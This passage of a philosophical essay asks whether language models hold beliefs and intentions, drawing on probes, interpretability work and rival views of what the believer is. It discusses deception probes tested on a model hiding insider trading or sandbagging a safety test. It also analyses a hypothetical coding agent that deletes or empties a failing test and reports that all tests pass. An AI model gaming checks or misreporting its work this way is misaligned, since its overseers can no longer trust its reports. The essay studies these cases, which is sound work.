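It is risky to make the same assumptions about machines. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that language models share no evolutionary history with us and work very differently from a brain. Their claim that models don't share our cultural history either is less clear, since models learn from human writing and repeat some human errors. But even when a machine's error looks like a human one, it can have a different source.

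Suppose a supplier overcharges the theatre by a few pounds every month, and Ruth's assistant never mentions it. She would suspect a human bookkeeper of carelessness or boredom. The assistant may fail to compare the amount charged with the amount owed, or it may compare them and ignore the difference because its training rewarded it for finishing quickly. Ruth would want to know which, because a reminder might fix the first fault but not the second. She could test the assistant with larger overcharges and different deadlines, but her experience with bookkeepers would not help her much in choosing tests that distinguish the two faults.

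### How a probe works

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose to look for beliefs inside the network. Unlike Ona's linguist, interpreters of machines can record every number in the network, change any of them, and rerun the same conversation from the start.

A language model represents the words of a sentence as numbers, called *activations*, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. A *probe* is a separate, usually very simple program that receives some of these activations, but not the sentence itself, and estimates something about the sentence, such as whether it is true. Researchers train such a probe on sentences they have labelled true or false, then test it on new ones.

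Imagine that the network used only two numbers per word. At the end of "Paris is in France" they are 3 and 1, and at the end of "Paris is in Spain" they are 1 and 3. If other true and false sentences follow the same pattern, a probe can subtract the second number from the first and count a positive result as true. A real probe does this with thousands of numbers. It multiplies each activation x by a weight w and adds the results to a constant b, which gives a score

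s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

The probe can then turn the score s into a probability of truth, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far the sentence's activations lie in that direction.

A probe can do well on such a test without having found anything like a belief. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem. The probes may have been detecting that "Paris", "capital" and "France" belong together, which is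 true whether or not the sentence contains "not".

### Four standards for a belief

After this failure, Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards that an inner state should meet before anyone calls it a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the state to match the truth on questions that the model should be able to answer. If beliefs help to explain why the model succeeds, most of them must be true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to the principle of charity. A linguist interpreting an unfamiliar language starts with sentences about rain and chairs, not monetary policy, and someone testing a probe should likewise start with settled facts. But on settled facts, the true claims are also the ones that are easy to check online and that scientists accept, so accuracy alone cannot show which of these properties the probe has found.

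*Coherence* concerns how the estimates fit together. A state that marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and "the cup is not to the right of the dog" as false. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent believer will not be confident of both answers. Coherence isn't enough either, since statements that are true in the Sherlock Holmes stories are also largely consistent with one another.

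*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on arithmetic. Without it, researchers could not use a probe on questions whose answers they don't know. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction marking truth could differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that uniformity is a practical requirement and that many theories of belief do without it. An interpretationist has no reason to insist on it, since a person might store what she knows about cities and numbers in different ways and still have beliefs about both.

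*Use* requires the state to affect what the model does, as a belief would. Suppose someone tells a model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations to move "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the scale. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the altered state as a belief. Such experiments also test the condition that Block's machine failed, because changing one state should change many answers.

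It is hard to test thoroughly how a model uses a belief, because the belief's effect depends on the model's goals. Researchers therefore need some idea of those goals, and this same difficulty led them to look inside the model.

In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein also argued for looking inside because they thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. They thought bets would not help, because a model cannot collect its winnings. This argument is weaker now that Smolin and Wilder have offered models bets for imaginary points, in 2026, and found that the strongest models' bets fitted their other answers well. But better behavioural evidence doesn't remove the problems raised by Block's machine or Vera's smoking.

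### The board inside Othello-GPT

Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for inner representations is already strong. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues built in 2023. In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and turn over each other's discs by surrounding them. Li's team trained a network to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They trained probes to estimate from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

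The probes might have reconstructed the board themselves, because the activations must carry information about the list of moves and a probe could have learned the rules. The researchers therefore used the probes to find the activations that seemed to represent a disc, and altered them to change the disc's colour. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have reached that position. This is hard to explain unless the network itself was using a representation of the board. However, a later study suggested that the network uses thousands of narrow rules, rather than a few general principles, to choose its next move from the board.

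Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representing the world. The models' inner states carry information, affect their output and, in some areas, support sensible reasoning. The structure of these states can also match the structure of what they represent. For instance, models trained only on text place colour words in an arrangement that partly matches how similar people judge the colours to be. Some theories require representations to arise from a process like natural selection, and Goldstein and Levinstein think training is similar enough.

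They don't conclude that models have beliefs, because they hold that beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act as well as representations. A map represents a town without believing anything about it. Programming assistants provide better evidence of such dispositions than earlier chatbots did, because they divide a task into parts, run tests and change the plan when something fails. Against this, training may have left the assistants with a patchwork of tendencies that different prompts bring out. Users also set the assistants' goals, although the guide dog's goals came from someone else too.

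Researchers have since found inner steps in much larger models. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity that represented Texas, followed by the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by use, since the altered state combined with something else the model had learned, and the result was a new and suitable answer. But the method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

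Probes have improved too. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), trained a simple probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on tasks in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly in a safety test. Given one deceptive and one honest answer picked at random, the probe scored the deceptive one higher 96 to 99.9 per cent of the time, depending on the task. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers. The researchers still didn't consider it a reliable defence. It also detects deception rather than belief. A deceiver usually says something she believes is false, but a probe could learn the signs of deceit without learning what the model believes.

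### Logging a machine's thoughts

Chalmers wants to go beyond separate probes with a programme he calls *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining a system's mechanisms and behaviour by its attitudes to propositions. He starts from the computational facts about a network, such as its weights and activations, and relevant facts about its surroundings, rather than from physical facts like those Lewis used for Karl. Engineers can know nearly all the computational facts about a language model, so the task is practical for machines.

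Chalmers's aim is a *thought log*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining is also disposed to accept endless other claims, such as that either it is raining or Paris is in Peru. He suggests recording only the attitudes active at the time, or the most significant ones.

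Existing methods provide parts of such a log. In 2024 Anthropic used a *sparse autoencoder* to break up the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features, many of which seemed to stand for a single concept. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model's answers kept returning to the bridge. But a list of active concepts isn't a list of thoughts, as the example of *kill* and *humans* showed. Jiahai Feng and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by training one probe for names, another for countries and a third to detect which name the network had linked to which country. Their method can recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", though so far only in small artificial worlds.

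Attitudes are harder to identify than propositions. Researchers can train a probe for truth because they know which sentences are true, but they have no list of a model's real goals to train a probe for desire. Chalmers warns that the reasoning models often write out may be an inaccurate record of why they gave their answers.

Experiments that change what a model has stored show that its belief-like states can be partial. Researchers altered one model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as someone with that belief would. But when given the opening "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

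More recently, researchers have trained language models to take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. Goldstein and Levinstein report that these *activation oracles* have uncovered bad tendencies that later training had introduced into a model. Unlike a probe, an oracle can answer questions that nobody planned for. But its answer is also text from a language model, so someone has to decide what it means and whether to trust it.

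### Does inner evidence need interpreting too?

A thermostat shows how researchers can learn about a machine by changing its internal states. It stores two numbers, 18 and 20, and the heating is on. If an engineer changes the 18 to 25, the heating goes off, but the sensor restores the 18 at the next reading. If she changes the 20 to 25 instead, the 25 stays and the heating runs until the room reaches 25 degrees. The first number works like a belief because the sensor corrects it to match the room, and the second works like a goal because the heating changes the room to match it. This would be harder to discover just by watching the heating go on and off. Similar experiments might show whether Ruth's assistant fails to register the overcharge or registers it and lets it pass.

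Inner evidence can also count against the explanation that Vera has no goals. Imagine a machine with her habit that stores a 1 for smoking and a 0 for not smoking. If swapping the numbers makes it stop smoking, its choice depends on them. But its circuits don't show whether the numbers are values that it maximises or costs that it perversely seeks. Engineers can describe the same machine as maximising a reward or minimising a cost by changing a sign. We still need the principle that a system tends to pursue what it wants to rule out the perverse reading.

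The same problem arises for truth. If we reverse all of a coherent probe's verdicts, a statement and its negation still get opposite verdicts, so checking for opposite verdicts can't distinguish the two probes. Sentences with "and" don't settle by themselves which probe is right. The original probe labels "A and B" true only when it labels both parts true, while the reversed probe labels it true when it labels either part true, which is how a coherent believer would treat "or". To reject the reversed probe, we must assume that the model takes "and" to mean *and*, or that it is mostly right about where Paris is. Ona's linguist had to make the same kind of assumption before he could connect "sela bo" with rain.

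An interpreter who looks inside the machine has more evidence and fewer explanations to choose from, but she still needs charity and evidence from behaviour. Suppose Ruth's assistant keeps telling her that the theatre has paid the electrician, but a probe indicates that it doesn't believe this. If altering the state the probe detected would never change anything the assistant does, that state isn't a belief. If altering it changes which bills the assistant pays when Ruth is away, she has reason to think that the assistant has been misleading her. In both cases, whether the inner state matters depends on what the assistant would do in other circumstances. An interpretationist has to decide whether inner causes matter in themselves only in cases like Block's, where two systems would do the same in every circumstance.

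## Is the believer the model, the conversation or the character?

The network behind Ruth's assistant answers thousands of other people at the same time. Suppose Ruth tells it that the Alhambra, a theatre in the next town, closed last month. In another conversation, Omar, who hires out stage lights, shows it an email from the Alhambra about next week's performance. When each of them asks whether the Alhambra is open, the model tells Ruth no and Omar yes. Whether anything has contradicted itself depends on what, if anything, holds these beliefs.

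Taylor held that meaning must be *for a subject*, and warned that identifying the subject "may be one of the most difficult problems". Without a subject, he thought, any choice about what counts as the same meaning is arbitrary, like the choice between the different patterns two people see in a snow crystal. He was thinking of societies. The problem hardly arises for a single person, who has one body and one memory. A language model's hardware doesn't identify a subject in the same way, because one machine may process many conversations at once, and a single conversation may move between machines in different cities.

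In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call this the *individuation problem*, the problem of determining which processes and outputs belong to the same mind. They point out that even someone who regards talk of machine minds as a useful fiction has to solve it, because she must decide how many minds the fiction includes.

### The trained model

The best reason for treating the trained model as the believer is that most of what a chatbot seems to know comes from training. It gives Ruth and Omar the same answers about the capital of France and the dangers of arsenic because both conversations use the same weights, so anyone who has seen its answers in one conversation can predict them in the other. On this view, we could say that the model has no opinion about whether the Alhambra is open, only a tendency to accept what users tell it, so it need not believe both that the Alhambra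 is open and that it is closed.

Chalmers rejects the view that the believer is the model. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he objects that a model is an abstract mathematical function, that it doesn't change during a conversation as its instances do, and that its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit one description. Goldstein and Lederman agree with the last point, which matters most to an interpretationist. A defender can answer the objection about abstractness more easily, by identifying the believer with the model as run on computers. But the model would still be an odd believer, because it couldn't learn that a theatre has closed, however many times people told it. At best, the trained model has a fixed stock of beliefs that only further training can change.

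Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, find it implausible that the model is, as some people picture it, an alien creature that wears the friendly assistant as a mask. They cite evidence that outside its usual dialogues a chatbot's model behaves much as it did before its training as an assistant, and can produce text that makes no psychological sense. If so, the model has no steady aims behind the mask for an interpreter to discover.

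### The running conversation

If the believer is the conversation, Ruth and Omar are dealing with two believers that disagree, like two people who have read different newspapers, and neither believer contradicts itself. Goldstein and Lederman also ascribe beliefs and desires at this level, because what happens in a conversation affects what the model says next in it.

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports Chalmers's response to the worry that a conversation is too scattered to be one thing if several machines process it. Chalmers compares the conversation to an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents while the customer shops, even though computers around the world may store and update it. He also draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have an operation that separates their memories of work from their memories of home.

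The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting partner in a conversation with a chatbot is an illusion. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver, the next from one in Virginia and the next from one in Texas, and he argues that only the written record connects them. That would be like a series of doctors sharing a patient's notes but not each other's memories.

Beckmann and Butlin answer that Birch has overlooked what the network stores. As it processes each word, it saves numbers that it reuses when processing later words. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction after the 101st word or fragment draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles a plan. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a line ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Activity representing "rabbit"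 appeared before Claude began the new line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

When a conversation moves to another machine running the same model, that machine usually reprocesses the text and computes nearly the same numbers. A different model cannot use the old numbers, so if it took over after the first two words of the rhyming line, it would form its own plan and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore take the believer to be a *virtual instance*, one model's processing of one conversation, and say that changing the model creates a new mind. Chalmers prefers the *thread*, which continues through a change of model if the new model takes over the conversation.

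Most of Ruth's predictions would still hold after such a change. If the provider replaces the model overnight, the new model's replies will still state that the Alhambra has closed, because that information is in the thread. An interpretationist can treat this as one continuing belief, while someone who identifies a belief with an inner state will say that a new belief with the same content has replaced the old one. Unwritten plans, like the one for the rhyme, are more likely to be lost, so the thread is a better subject for some attitudes than for others.

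### The character

In "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds propose that a chatbot plays a part, and that we should treat what it says about its thoughts as belonging to that part. One of their examples is a game of twenty questions in which the model says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. But if the player regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that fits them equally well. Unlike a person playing the game, the model had apparently not settled on an object.

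On this account, the model produces what a well-informed assistant would say to Ruth and to Omar, and needn't believe either answer itself. The characters also look like poor candidates for believers because they are so numerous and short-lived. Beckmann and Butlin think recent research makes some of them look more substantial. They reserve the word *persona* for a stable set of dispositions that researchers can identify again in other conversations.

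Christina Lu and colleagues had three models answer questions in 275 roles, such as analyst, ghost and bohemian, and averaged the activations for each role. In the model Gemma, whose activations have more than 4,000 dimensions, four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. The same share took eight directions in Qwen and nineteen in Llama. The direction that accounted for the most variation had roles like the helpful assistant at one end and ghosts and demons at the other. Other researchers found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects, as if it had switched to another persona.

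Beckmann and Butlin add a small experiment of their own. They used a conversation that had led Qwen to adopt a character that describes itself as conscious, which Chalmers calls "Aura". They asked the model ten times who it was, and it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then altered the numbers it had stored while writing its earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant persona but leaving the text unchanged, and the model called itself a language model all ten times. They consider the result preliminary, but it suggests that a persona persists through these stored numbers as well as through the text.

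Beckmann and Butlin develop two views from this evidence. On the *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. Ruth's and Omar's assistants are still two believers, and if Ruth's conversation drifted into Aura, a third would take over. It would start with access to everything the assistant had learned about the theatre, which makes it look like the same mind with a new personality. They compare this case to that of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but we usually think he survived.

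On the *model-persona view*, a mind consists of the mechanisms that produce a persona wherever it appears, so Ruth and Omar are talking to the same assistant. Someone who lost her account and got the model to produce Aura again could say she had found her old friend. The drawback is that one mind believes both that the Alhambra is open and that it is closed. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this mind has branches, and that different beliefs on different branches are no stranger than different beliefs at different times. But someone who changes her mind can compare her old opinion with her new one and see that one must be wrong. The mind can't make this comparison across branches, because they never meet. The view also requires personas to have natural boundaries, and there is still little evidence that they do.

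A character that the model is only acting has a weaker claim to be the believer. Suppose Omar asks the model to play a jealous rival who insists that the Alhambra has closed. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 study in which models played historical figures convincingly while their inner representations of what is true stayed largely the same. Training that made a model broadly malicious changed those representations more. So the jealous rival probably has no belief of its own about the Alhambra, although a deeper change of persona might bring different beliefs.

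### Reasoning twice about the same case

Ruth and Omar gave the model different evidence. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder looked for differences between runs that started from identical text. They used 30 cases from each of their three domains and two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, for instance about how likely a player was to be the werewolf, without being asked for a numerical probability. Smolin and Wilder then had the model continue each piece five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 25 answers per case.

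The shared reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a case. If the reasoning had made no difference, answers that followed the same piece of reasoning would have been no more alike than answers that followed different pieces. The share would be exactly half if, for example, the averages for the different pieces had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and the answers following each piece also had a standard deviation of ten points around their average. Both variances would be 100, so the reasoning would account for 100 out of 200.

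They also asked the model all 16 of their original questions after each piece of reasoning. They then predicted each answer using evidence from either the same branch or another branch of the same case. Evidence from another branch still helped, but evidence from the same branch usually predicted better, sometimes much better.

These results count against treating the trained model as the only believer, since an observer who ignores the branch loses information about what the model will do next. They also count against treating each branch as entirely separate from the others, since the branches agree on some things, such as which patients look healthier than others. The figure of one half covers only disagreement about the same case and leaves out this agreement.

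Smolin and Wilder had expected an answer somewhere in between, because training gives all the branches common knowledge while reasoning and new evidence can separate them. Their method measures how closely the beliefs of different candidates agree. They conclude only that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from the model's, and they don't claim to have settled which entity has the beliefs. It is a further question how much agreement makes two branches one believer. Disagreement alone doesn't show that there are two, since one doctor may make different estimates about the same patient on different days.

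Smolin and Wilder also did not vary the character, so they could not compare personas with conversations. They did not give one model's reasoning to another model either. If a second model drew the same conclusions from the same reasoning, the belief would seem to be tied to the text, as we would expect on Chalmers's thread view. If it drew different conclusions, that would support the view that the believer is the virtual instance.

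### May an interpretationist choose the best predictor?

For an interpretationist, the believer is whichever candidate we can best explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. This could make the theory too easy to satisfy. We could group together every conversation in which the model has said that the Alhambra is open and call the group one believer, and it would never contradict itself. But we couldn't tell whether the next conversation belonged to this believer until the model had answered. An ascription of belief, like Taylor's goal laws, is testable only if it can fail, so an interpretationist should have to identify the believer before seeing what it says.

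Goldstein and Lederman add that the beliefs and desires we attribute should be fairly simple and that we should not divide the system too finely. A single step that produces one word involves too little behavior for a belief to explain.

Keeling and Street show how such standards can rule out a subject. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons, she as a ruthless queen and he as a bard. Callum can predict Roberta's next remark by asking what the queen wants, but he can predict it just as well by asking what Roberta wants and how she imagines the queen. The second method also works when the game breaks down, for instance if the bard starts discussing fluid mechanics and Roberta stops to complain about the rules. Attributing minds only to the two players therefore explains more than attributing minds to their characters as well, so the queen and the bard have no minds of their own.

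They argue that a chatbot's character is different because nobody behind it plays Roberta's part. The model has no coherent psychology apart from the character, and the user isn't making the character up. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck befriends a volleyball he names Wilson. A second castaway would have no reason to share Chuck's expectations of Wilson, whereas two users can test and correct their predictions about a chatbot in the same way.

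This argument works well for the assistant, but not for every character it plays. If Omar's jealous rival starts urging him to burn down the Alhambra, the assistant will probably stop playing the rival and refuse, much as Roberta stopped the game. An interpreter who knows only the rival's beliefs and desires won't predict this.

More than one subject may still meet these standards. Attributing beliefs to the trained model is a convenient way to predict what a chatbot will say about arsenic, but for the Alhambra it is better to attribute them to the conversation. An interpretationist can accept both subjects, just as we can say that a newspaper and its editor both think the minister lied. She must then accept that "Did it contradict itself?" has no answer until we say which subject we mean.

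### Whose point of view?

Taylor could not let the observer choose in this way, because significance doesn't depend on how an observer prefers to count. A vet may find it easier to predict what a litter of kittens will eat than what any one of them will, but the individual kitten is still the one that is hungry. Good predictions might help us find a being to whom things matter, but they could not make it the subject. If nothing matters to any of the candidates, then for Taylor none of them is the subject, any more than a pattern in the snow crystal is.

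He allowed that a subject may be a group, but this doesn't help the model-persona view. Ruth's assistant and Omar's have similar dispositions but no dealings with each other, so they have no common meanings in his sense.

Of the three, the conversation comes closest to having a single point of view. If Ruth pastes Omar's email into her conversation and it contradicts what she told the assistant, the assistant can notice this and ask which is right. Pasting the email into someone else's conversation changes nothing in Ruth's. But accounting software can also flag conflicting entries, and nobody thinks the conflict matters to the software.

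A machine's answer to whether it is the model, the conversation or the character would be hard to use, even if people are partly what they understand themselves to be, as Taylor held. In Beckmann and Butlin's experiment, changing some stored numbers was enough to replace the machine's answer with another. A drug might change what a woman says about herself just as completely, but we would know who had taken it without relying on her answer.

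## When can a machine be said to intend what it does?

Nadia, a programmer, asks an AI agent to repair the part of a website that calculates refunds. The agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. One of Nadia's tests, a short program that checks whether a refund is correct, keeps failing. The agent deletes this test, runs the others, and reports that all tests now pass. An interpretationist might say the agent believed that the test was failing and that deleting it would remove the failure. But the agent could have had these beliefs whether or not it meant to deceive her.

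An intention differs from a belief as a thermostat's target temperature differs from its reading of the room. Thompson (1998) reports in *Intention* that the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made this contrast with two lists. A shopper changes his basket to match his list, while a detective following him changes his own list to match the basket. Desires resemble the shopper's list too, but people want many things they never set out to get. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) therefore adopts Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's definition of intention as "choice with commitment", and adds the roles that the American philosopher Michael Bratman gave intention. A woman who intends to visit her sister on Sunday has to work out how to get there, turns down plans that would keep her at home, and checks that she is on the right train. She may expect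 to arrive tired without intending to.

### Three descriptions of a deleted test

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe noted that we speak of intention in three ways. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) illustrates them with a student who intends to finish a thesis by the end of the year, types certain words with the intention of finishing it, and is working on it intentionally. Anscombe remarked that it is implausible to call the word "equivocal" in such cases (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so a theory of intention should explain what connects the three uses.

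Anscombe connected them through the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. Suppose a man moving a handle up and down is pumping water and also tapping out a rhythm. If asked why he is pumping, he can say that he wants to fill the tank, but if asked why he is tapping out that rhythm, he may say he didn't know he was. His action is intentional *under the description* "pumping water" but not "tapping out a rhythm". In an example that Frey (2023) discusses, Smith asks Jones why he is waking up poor Fido. Smith assumes that Jones is doing this on purpose, and Jones can reject the question by rejecting that assumption.

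Nadia's agent changed a file, made the tests pass and perhaps deceived her. Each description needs its own evidence.

The agent deleted the test file intentionally if it was aiming at that file. It was doing so if its command named the test and it would have looked for the test elsewhere had Nadia moved it. If it only ran a command to clear out old files in a folder where the test happened to be, the deletion was accidental.

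The machine intended to make the tests pass if its behaviour depended on whether they were passing. It ran them again straight after deleting the failing test, which is some evidence of this. The evidence would be stronger if it left the test alone whenever a colleague had already repaired the refund code, or if it changed the refund that the test expects when it was blocked from deleting the test. Deleting the test and changing the expected refund have little in common except that they remove the failure. Neither makes a refund correct, so choosing them also suggests that correct refunds were not its aim.

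Showing that the agent meant to deceive Nadia requires different evidence, because its report was literally true and may have misled her as a side effect. If it deletes failing tests just as readily when nobody will read the results, or tells her about the deletion without being asked, it probably wasn't trying to mislead her. But suppose it deletes tests openly when she has said she doesn't mind, and otherwise replaces each one with an empty test of the same name so that the total stays the same. We would then have to mention what Nadia will think to explain the difference.

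### Would it act if it already had the result?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of reasoning into a formal test. It defines only the intention *with which* an agent acts, the second of Anscombe's three ways of speaking. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed.

Let π be what the agent does, π′ something else it could have done, and EU the expected utility for the agent. The agent intends the outcomes in a set Y if

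EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y guaranteed),

and the inequality no longer holds when anything is removed from Y. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to him and the garage 30. Burning it gives him 70, and leaving it alone gives him 0. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, leaving it alone would give him 100, so he intends to get the payment. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

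The definition uses sets because people often act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and none of these would be enough alone. She intends all three, but she doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because it plays no part in her decision.

The calculation must use the agent's own beliefs about the world. For example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

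Researchers rarely know a machine's utilities or its picture of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. Observers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. The two versions agree if the system would choose the best available action whichever outcome was guaranteed, and would change its behaviour only if it gained by doing so.

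They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Researchers trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end of the level, so collecting the coin had not been its reason for going there. A program trained with coins in many places changed its route when the coin was moved. Like Taylor's goal laws for animals, the test depends on what the system does when the usual route no longer leads to the goal.

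Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it gave clues about a long yellow fruit. It stopped if the user had already said "banana" but kept giving clues if the user had said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", so it pursued a means as well as an end.

Another case shows how the test can mislead. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken at face value, the change implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have registered what the text was about until he named the explosive, or that naming it made avoiding harm weigh more heavily against being helpful.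 Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. The same could happen if Nadia told her agent, "I'm already sure the refund code works." This guarantees the belief a deceiver would want her to have, but it might also make the agent suspect that she is testing its honesty.

The behavioural test is also easy to pass. If a room were certain to stay at 20 degrees, a thermostat would leave the heating off, so by this test it intends to keep the room warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it suits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational agent. That is a reasonable answer for an interpretationist, who already needs a condition like this for belief.

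Commitment, in Bratman's sense, is harder to find in a single reply. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring systems from 0 to 4 on each of five features: purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time, and coherence. They use the average to decide how much human oversight a system needs, without claiming that the system is conscious. They have not yet validated the proposal. The average can also hide what matters for intention. A system that scored 0 on commitment and 4 on everything else would average 3.2, which falls in the second-highest of their five levels, the one they associate with persistent pursuit of goals.

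### Moves in a chat game

GPT-4 had an aim in the banana experiment because Ward and colleagues gave it one. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, argues that a chatbot has no ordinary reasons for speaking. He starts from Dennett's theory and accepts that chatbots have beliefs. When he asked ChatGPT about Honoré de Balzac's wedding, it said that Balzac married in Berdychiv, that his bride was there that day, and that anyone who wanted to see where he married should go there. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these answers without ascribing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv.

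People inform and warn each other because they need cooperation to live, but a language model has no needs that informing anyone would meet. Frankish therefore ascribes to it just one basic desire, to play what he calls the *chat game*. A player receives text and has to produce a reply that would be cooperative by the standards of human conversation, that is, informative, truthful, relevant and clear. ChatGPT mentions Berdychiv because it wants to play the chat game and that is a good move, just as a chess computer moves its queen because it wants to play chess. On this view, ChatGPT doesn't assert, advise or apologise. Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but hardly any desires.

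Frankish's argument from needs would also rule out desires in a chess computer, which has no needs, yet he ascribes to it a desire to play chess because this helps to predict its moves. By that standard, Nadia's agent wants the tests to pass if ascribing that desire predicts what it does. His argument from simplicity is better. He argues that the desire to play the chat game predicts everything a chatbot writes, so we have no reason to ascribe other desires to it, whereas we ascribe more to people because their words are connected with so much else that they do. This contrast was fair for the chatbots he discussed, but it is weaker for agents that edit files and pay bills. Even if we treat Nadia's agent as playing a larger game, in which deleting a file is a move, we can't predict whether it will repair the code or delete the test without knowing what counts as winning, which again requires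 knowing what it desires.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports a related dispute about *communicative intention*, the intention to convey something to someone. Montemayor denied that GPT-3 had any, because it lacked communicative goals and could not take part in activities with a shared purpose. Attah replies that language models may have communicative intentions in a weak sense, which requires only "degrees of freedom within a system of choices". He thinks models mainly lack metalinguistic agency, or control over language itself. Freire and colleagues doubt that a wide range of possible outputs is enough, and conclude that there is no strong evidence of genuine intentionality in current systems.

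They are right about Attah's condition as they report it, because a program that picks words at random also has many outputs open to it. A speaker has to choose words for their effect on the listener. GPT-4's clues about the yellow fruit come closer to this, since it stopped giving them once the user had said the word. But getting someone to say "banana" is different from telling them something. Montemayor's demand for a shared purpose better fits a case like Ruth's, where she and her assistant were both trying to find out why the figure for hiring lights was too high.

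### Why deception is hard to label

To deceive Nadia, the agent must believe that the refund code is faulty and intend her to believe otherwise. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers can seldom establish both. Testing a deception detector requires examples reliably labelled as deceptive or honest, and the three researchers think that we don't have enough of them.

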